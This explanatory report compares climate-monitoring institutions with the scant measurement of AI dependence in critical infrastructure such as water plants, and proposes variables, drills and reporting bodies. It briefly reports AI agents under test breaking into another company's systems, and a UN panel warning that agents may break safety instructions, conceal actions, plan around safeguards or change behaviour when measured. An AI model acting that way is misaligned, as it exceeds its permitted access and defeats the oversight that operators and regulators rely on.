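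Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 as a tool for planning to mid-century, finding that cumulative emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the scenario's. This match offers limited support, since scenarios that start from the same year differ little in cumulative emissions after 15 years. A better defence is that warming could cause the carbon cycle to leave more CO2 in the atmosphere, so lower emissions might still produce high concentrations. RCP8.5 is also useful for studying models because very strong warming makes a model's response easier to distinguish from natural variation.

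Critics were right to object to how SSP5-8.5 was labeled. The scenario is a reasonable stress test but a poor forecast, and researchers who confused the two misled their readers even when their models were sound.

Many low scenarios bring temperatures back down by removing huge amounts of CO2 from the air. According to the UNFCCC text, doing this on land carries risks for food and water security.

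### Weak estimates of economic damage

Climate scenarios are least reliable in their estimates of economic damage. In William Nordhaus's 2016 model, 3°C of warming reduces world output by about 2%. Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimated a 12% loss for each degree. Economists can't run a controlled experiment on the world economy, so they infer damage from how economies responded to past weather, and they disagree about whether a hot year lowers growth temporarily or permanently.

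*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) projected that world income would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate change. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) then found that the results depended heavily on faulty data for Uzbekistan. Leaving that country out cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. Their mid-century estimate fell only to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

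By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had used the paper's damage function in its November 2024 scenarios, which showed much larger losses than its earlier ones. After the retraction, any bank that had used those losses in a stress test had to work out how far its results depended on the paper. The physical parts of the scenarios, such as temperature, were unaffected.

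Critics were able to find the error because the data and code were public, but they found it only after central banks had adopted the estimate.

### A long construction, now short of money

The system grew in stages, mostly without an overall plan:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1873 | Weather services found the International Meteorological Organization, WMO's predecessor |
| 1958 | The Mauna Loa record begins |
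| 1988 | Governments create the IPCC |
| 1992 | GCOS starts work; countries agree the UNFCCC |
| 1995 | CMIP begins |
| 2003 | UN climate talks adopt an earlier version of the monitoring principles |
| 2021 | WMO adopts a single data policy |
| 2024 | First reports due under the Paris Agreement's common rules |

Scientists had been measuring CO2 at Mauna Loa for 34 years when GCOS was established, and the first of those common reports was due 32 years later. Bombelli recounts that the IPCC's first report and a world climate conference, both in 1990, called for better global observation.

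Much of this depends on voluntary payments and a few rich countries. Fischer (2025), in *GCOS Statement to COP30-SBSTA63*, warned that the GCOS secretariat would close after 2027 without new money. GCOS's *Statement at SBSTA 64* (2026) described the programme as still "at serious risk" and reported shrinking networks of ground-based instruments and possible single points of failure.

*One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026) reports that the United States owes WMO about 30 million Swiss francs for 2025 and 2026. COP31 called for more support for observing systems, but that does not guarantee funding. The finance committee of WCRP, the programme behind CMIP, assumed it would lose its US funding when it planned its 2026 spending. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that IPCC authors have published an open letter about a funding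 crunch and the timing of their reports.

Some monitoring instruments have already been lost. *Alaskans Reel From the Loss of National Science Foundation Ocean-Monitoring Instruments* (Dobbyn, 2026) describes the US government's decision to decommission a system of deep-water sensors, a decision that scientists in Alaska called ill-timed. A later government could pay for new sensors, but the record would still have a gap for the years in between.

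## Why AI in infrastructure has no equivalent, and how far the comparison holds

Every component of the climate system has some counterpart for AI, but most cover only finance, depend on companies volunteering, or have barely started.

| Climate component | Nearest AI counterpart | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed variables | Financial Stability Board's indicators | Written for finance; each authority chooses its own measures |
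| Long records | US Census Bureau's questions on AI | Since 2023, with the main question reworded in 2025 |
| Open data | AI developers' usage reports | Voluntary; no figures for power or water companies |
| Compulsory inventories | Registers under the EU's AI Act and DORA | AI Act registers start in December 2027; DORA's have no field for AI |
| Shared scenarios | British and G7 exercises for finance | Planned or under way; most concern attacks that use AI |
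| Model comparison | Tests of whether language models share errors | Exam questions and CVs; no common test on grid or water data |
| Assessment body | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel on AI | Both publishing; neither collects data from operators |

### Assessors without measurements

Assessment bodies are the most advanced of these counterparts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which roughly 100 experts write and about 30 countries back. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

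The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 experts from all regions, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas the panel covered in July, one of which combines security, systems and the environment.

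The panel can work much faster than the IPCC, which takes five years or more to complete a full assessment. In September 2026, the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

However, both bodies review other people's research. The Mauna Loa record was already 30 years old when governments created the IPCC, so its authors had data to assess. The panel was created before comparable measurements of AI in infrastructure existed. Its brief warns that a local failure of AI agents could spread across organisations and borders, but no authority could tell the panel how many power or water companies rely on the same agents.

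### Why the measurements don't exist

A tonne of CO2 is the same in France and in Texas, but people use "AI" to mean many different things. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that the term has no clear definition and limits its assessment to large systems based on deep learning. That scope suits a study of energy use but would exclude the random forests that help run the Hwaseong water plant. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how official definitions have shifted between the OECD, the EU and the UN since 2019, and criticises the newest wording for leaving out the people who build AI. Counts made under different definitions can't be compared.

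Even with an agreed definition, people would still have to decide what to count. The United States had this problem when it tried to list its critical infrastructure after the attacks of 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations one by one. An AI inventory could easily become just as inconsistent, with one utility listing its AI assistant once and another listing each of the forty tasks its assistant helps with.

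Secrecy is a second obstacle. Nobody owned the air over Hawaii, but operators and their suppliers own the records of AI use and have commercial and security reasons to keep them private. Schön and colleagues found that corporate opacity limited how precisely they could quantify AI's environmental harm. Weather services get better forecasts by sharing data, but a water company gains nothing by telling its neighbour which model it uses, at least until a shared fault affects both.

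The United States has also made confidential sharing harder. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended arrangements that had supported private discussions between companies and officials since 2006. The Congressional Research Service reports that a replacement was under consideration in early 2026.

Some of the data may not exist. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that too many operators can't find the root cause of an incident because they monitor their office computers but not their plant equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells plant monitoring. He reports that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 for the industry, though some of that gap may be because better-run companies buy more monitoring. His basic point doesn't depend on the figure,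 since a plant that keeps no log of what its AI recommended can't include those recommendations in an incident report.

Responsibility for collecting the data is split too. The United States divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. If hospitals, power stations and water companies all use one supplier's model, three agencies each see part of its customer list. The current administration wants to move most of this work to the states, which could create many more partial lists.

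### Records that go out of date

AI changes so quickly that early and late entries in a long record may not be comparable. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity grows three- to eightfold between annual surveys. A utility that answers yes to the same question in 2026 and 2027 could be describing very different tools.

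Operators can run the old and new versions of a model side by side, as climate scientists do with instruments, to see whether the new one gives different advice. This comparison doesn't help if the operator also uses the new version for more tasks.

This problem is less severe for measurements of the service itself. The amount of safe water a plant can produce without AI can be compared between 2026 and 2036, even if the plant has changed models. An authority that wants a record lasting decades should therefore prefer such measurements to counts of models or requests.

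There is also no physical law connecting AI use to harm. A physicist can calculate the extra heating from a given concentration of CO2, but if two utilities use AI to the same extent, one can lose 6% of its service and the other 36%. This contrast with climate is easy to exaggerate, because climate science has no law for economic damage either. Some of the most useful quantities in infrastructure, such as the hours of water left in a tank, can also be calculated with ordinary physics.

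Unlike CO2, operators may change their behaviour when they are measured if a score affects their costs, and AI agents may too. The UN panel warns that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, and it leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can plan around them. This is a good reason to be careful with tests in which the AI is running. It matters much less for a drill with the AI disconnected, because the model can't influence the result.

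Lack of a legal duty to report probably explains more of the gap in monitoring than lack of money, the last of the usual explanations. Montgomery (2026), a retired US admiral, told Congress that adversaries were exploiting "persistent under-investment in defense and resilience". But collecting basic data on AI dependence doesn't require expensive equipment such as satellites. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), by a council of scientists and executives who advised President Biden, judged that its proposals for government would not cost much relative to agencies' budgets. DORA requires thousands of financial firms to fill in registers, largely at their own expense.

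### The US review of sector risks

The United States did once order a national assessment of AI risks to infrastructure. An executive order of October 2023 required the lead agency for each sector to submit an assessment by January 2024 and then every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

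It examined 17 assessments, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector, against six activities that a sound risk assessment needs. None fully covered all six. Every agency identified uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks, including their likelihood. None produced a measure that combined the probability of an event with the size of the harm, so none could fully match remedies to risks.

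That omission matters. Suppose an agency faces a 1% chance a year of unsafe water for 300,000 people and a 50% chance that staff paste an internal memo into a chatbot. If its assessment lists both risks without the numbers, the agency has no basis for dealing with the water first.

The agencies said they had only 90 days. GAO also found that DHS's instructions had not covered all six activities. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still had gaps, including on likelihood. In December 2024 GAO recommended that DHS fix these gaps quickly, and DHS agreed.

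By February 2026 it had not done so. DHS had paused the relevant policy work during a wider review of federal preparedness and expected to finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after the recommendation. President Trump had revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due.

GAO was right about the gaps, but even a perfect template would not have filled them. Agencies would have had to enter probabilities that nobody had measured, for failures that operators had no duty to report. The likely result would have been 17 sets of guesses in a common format, which would be some improvement because they would be easier to criticise than guesses in different formats.

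### The case for copying climate science

The best argument for a climate-style monitoring programme is that nobody can go back and take a measurement they missed. Keeling's carbon dioxide record is valuable because he started it before anyone knew what the curve would look like. If a water company doesn't test in 2027 how much its staff can do without AI, no one will be able to find out in 2035, when those staff have retired and the old dosing tables are gone.

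Waiting for clear proof of harm is also risky. The UN panel warned in its July report that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pendleton and colleagues similarly argue that measures to make AI use in infrastructure resilient are affordable now, while companies are still designing and paying for their systems, but could become prohibitively expensive once the AI is built in. They cite the 1990s, when utilities began connecting equipment to the internet and took on security problems they are still struggling with. A workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the same history.

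The comparison also holds internationally. Operators in dozens of countries can use one developer's model, so a national regulator sees only some of the operators that would fail together.

The comparison is weaker on pace and averages. GCOS is taking about four years to revise its list of variables, which is reasonable for slow-changing things like ice sheets but far too slow for a list of AI models. A global average is also useful for the climate because CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, whereas one town's fallback can't make up for another's lack of it. If nine towns could run their water plants fully by hand and a tenth couldn't do so at all, the average would be 90%, but the tenth town would still have no water if its AI failed.

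The practices most worth copying from climate observers are writing down definitions, stating the accuracy of measurements, recording every change of method, and running old and new instruments together for a period before switching. The institutions of climate science would be harder to copy because they took decades to build and depend on cooperation between governments, which has no equivalent among infrastructure operators.

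### Learning from aviation, finance and nuclear power

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, says aviation, medicine and cyber security learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. She adds that these practices may not be enough for more capable AI agents.

Aviation's methods fit the problem of lost skills well. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which US pilots and controllers report mistakes, and those who report promptly get some protection from penalties. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A water regulator could copy both methods by collecting confidential reports of bad AI advice and requiring a minimum number of manual shifts every quarter. The manual-shift rule would work even without an agreed definition of AI. Near-miss reports would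 stay useful for less time than in aviation, because aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while a supplier may have replaced a faulty AI model before anyone spots the pattern.

Finance is the better comparison for dependence on shared suppliers. Its supervisors can demand confidential data from every firm, compare the answers and test how firms would react to one another. They can also add up losses in a common unit, money, though money is a poor measure of the harm when a hospital loses its water. Yet the Financial Stability Board found that, even with these powers, few authorities assess how critical an AI service is.

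Nuclear regulation is the most thorough. The NRC pools failure data across plants and keeps its own inspectors permanently at every US nuclear power station, which is possible because there are only a few dozen stations. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many with a handful of staff, and no regulator could station an inspector at each. Inspection this thorough would be more realistic for the seven organisations that run the country's regional power grids and markets, where one failure could also do far more damage than at a single water system.

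### Rules that never mention AI

One argument against monitoring AI separately is that a town needs safe water whether the disruption comes from a faulty model, a flood or a flu outbreak among staff. A regulator could instead require each company to supply, for example, 60% of normal output for 72 hours with any one of its computer systems out of action, and let the company decide how.

PCAST proposed something close to this. It wants each sector to define "minimum viable delivery objectives", the least service that operators must maintain even in adversity. Such a rule needs no definition of AI and doesn't go out of date when a supplier releases a new model. It would also judge companies on whether they had a fallback, such as well-trained staff, rather than on how much AI they used.

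This approach would probably cover most of the danger at a single operator. However, companies could each pass the test and still fail at the same time, and a model could give wrong doses without any system stopping. To find shared weaknesses, a regulator needs the names of suppliers and models, and to find wrong doses, it needs records of what the AI recommended. Both are modest additions to a general rule and do not require a separate system for monitoring all use of AI.

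### What reporting costs and what AI prevents

Reporting takes staff away from other work, and small utilities have few to spare. According to the Congressional Research Service, some US states declined to supply data for the national list of critical assets because of the cost and technical difficulty. CISA and others later told GAO that the resulting list was of little use.

The cost of monitoring depends heavily on its design, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI inventory takes each water system 40 hours a year at $60 an hour, or $2,400. Covering all 50,000 US community water systems would cost $120 million a year. Fewer than one in ten serve about four-fifths of the people, so limiting the requirement to the largest 5,000 would cut the cost to $12 million. A yearly drill that needed ten extra people for 24 hours at the same rate would add $14,400 per system, or $72 million across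 those 5,000 systems. The drills would cost six times as much as the inventories, but only the drills would measure fallback. Together they would cost about a third of a dollar a year for each person served.

AI also makes infrastructure safer in some ways, and a monitoring system that recorded only dependence would miss this. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. S&P Global (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a White House initiative launched in July 2026 that uses advanced AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Both accounts rely on officials' statements or expectations, and neither includes a count of failures prevented.

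A regulator would have to weigh the average benefit of AI against the risk of a shared fault. In an invented example, a hundred water companies each serve 10,000 people, and each has a 5% chance a year of supplying unsafe water, so an average of 50,000 people a year are affected. AI cuts the chance to 2% and the average to 20,000. But all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a shared fault affects all one million customers at once, which adds 10,000 to the average. The AI still prevents 20,000 cases a year. That benefit would disappear if the chance of a shared fault were 3%, and nobody has measured how likely such a fault is. Even at 1%, the region has to be ready for a year in which everyone needs bottled water at the same time.

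### Who would collect what

The most developed plan for collecting such data is PCAST's proposal for a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory. CISA's risk centre would build it with companies and a national laboratory or similar research body. The observatory would map infrastructure and its supply chains to identify single points of failure and heavy reliance on particular technologies. Sector agencies would then work with industry to fix the weaknesses.

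The observatory would be classified to protect its map from attackers, but outside researchers could then not check the map as they checked the retracted estimate of climate damage. That kind of outside checking is one of climate science's main strengths. There is no public sign that CISA has built the observatory, though it could exist in secret. AI was not the proposal's main focus. Its two leaders came from Microsoft and Google Cloud, whose services would feature prominently on any such map.

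PCAST paired the observatory with a set of indicators, including how much service an operator can deliver under manual control, how often staff practise it, and which suppliers could bring down a whole sector. Each figure would carry the date of its last assessment. Operators would report voluntarily, and agencies would publish who had reported and totals for each sector. PCAST also wanted stress tests lasting at least 24 hours, some without the internet and others with physical equipment under manual control. A plant that passed the manual test could presumably also run for a day without AI, since it would have lost its AI along with its other control software.

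Other proposals would do less to measure dependence. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI, although the operational resilience it recommends would also help when an operator's own AI fails. Designating AI as a critical sector, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would not measure operators' fallback either.

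No organization appears to have proposed a minimum set of variables specifically for AI dependence. The list below is one possible set, based on PCAST's indicators and existing duties in finance and aviation.

| Variable | Who would measure it | Who would collect it | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service maintained for 24 hours without AI | Operator, in a yearly drill | Sector regulator | PCAST's manual-control test |
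| Manual shifts worked in the past 90 days | Operator | Sector regulator | Airline pilots' recent-experience rule |
| Vendor, model, version and cloud region for each critical function | Operator, with notice of changes from the vendor | Sector regulator, then one national body | DORA register |
| Time needed to replace the AI | Operator | Sector regulator | DORA's scale of substitutability |
| AI advice that breached a safety limit | Operator's staff | Confidential reporting body | NASA's aviation reports |
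| Outages and faulty updates | AI developer or cloud host | National body | British rules for critical third parties |

Sector regulators would collect most of the data because they already know the operators and can judge whether a drill was realistic. The supplier data would have to go to a single national body, since no sector regulator could see that a hospital group and a power company use the same model. That body could publish totals, keep the names confidential, and compare lists of the most widely used models with its counterparts abroad.

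A regulator could start without waiting for the national body. For example, New York's audit of AI use by utilities covers companies the state already supervises. The auditors could ask each company how many manual shifts its staff had worked in the past 90 days.
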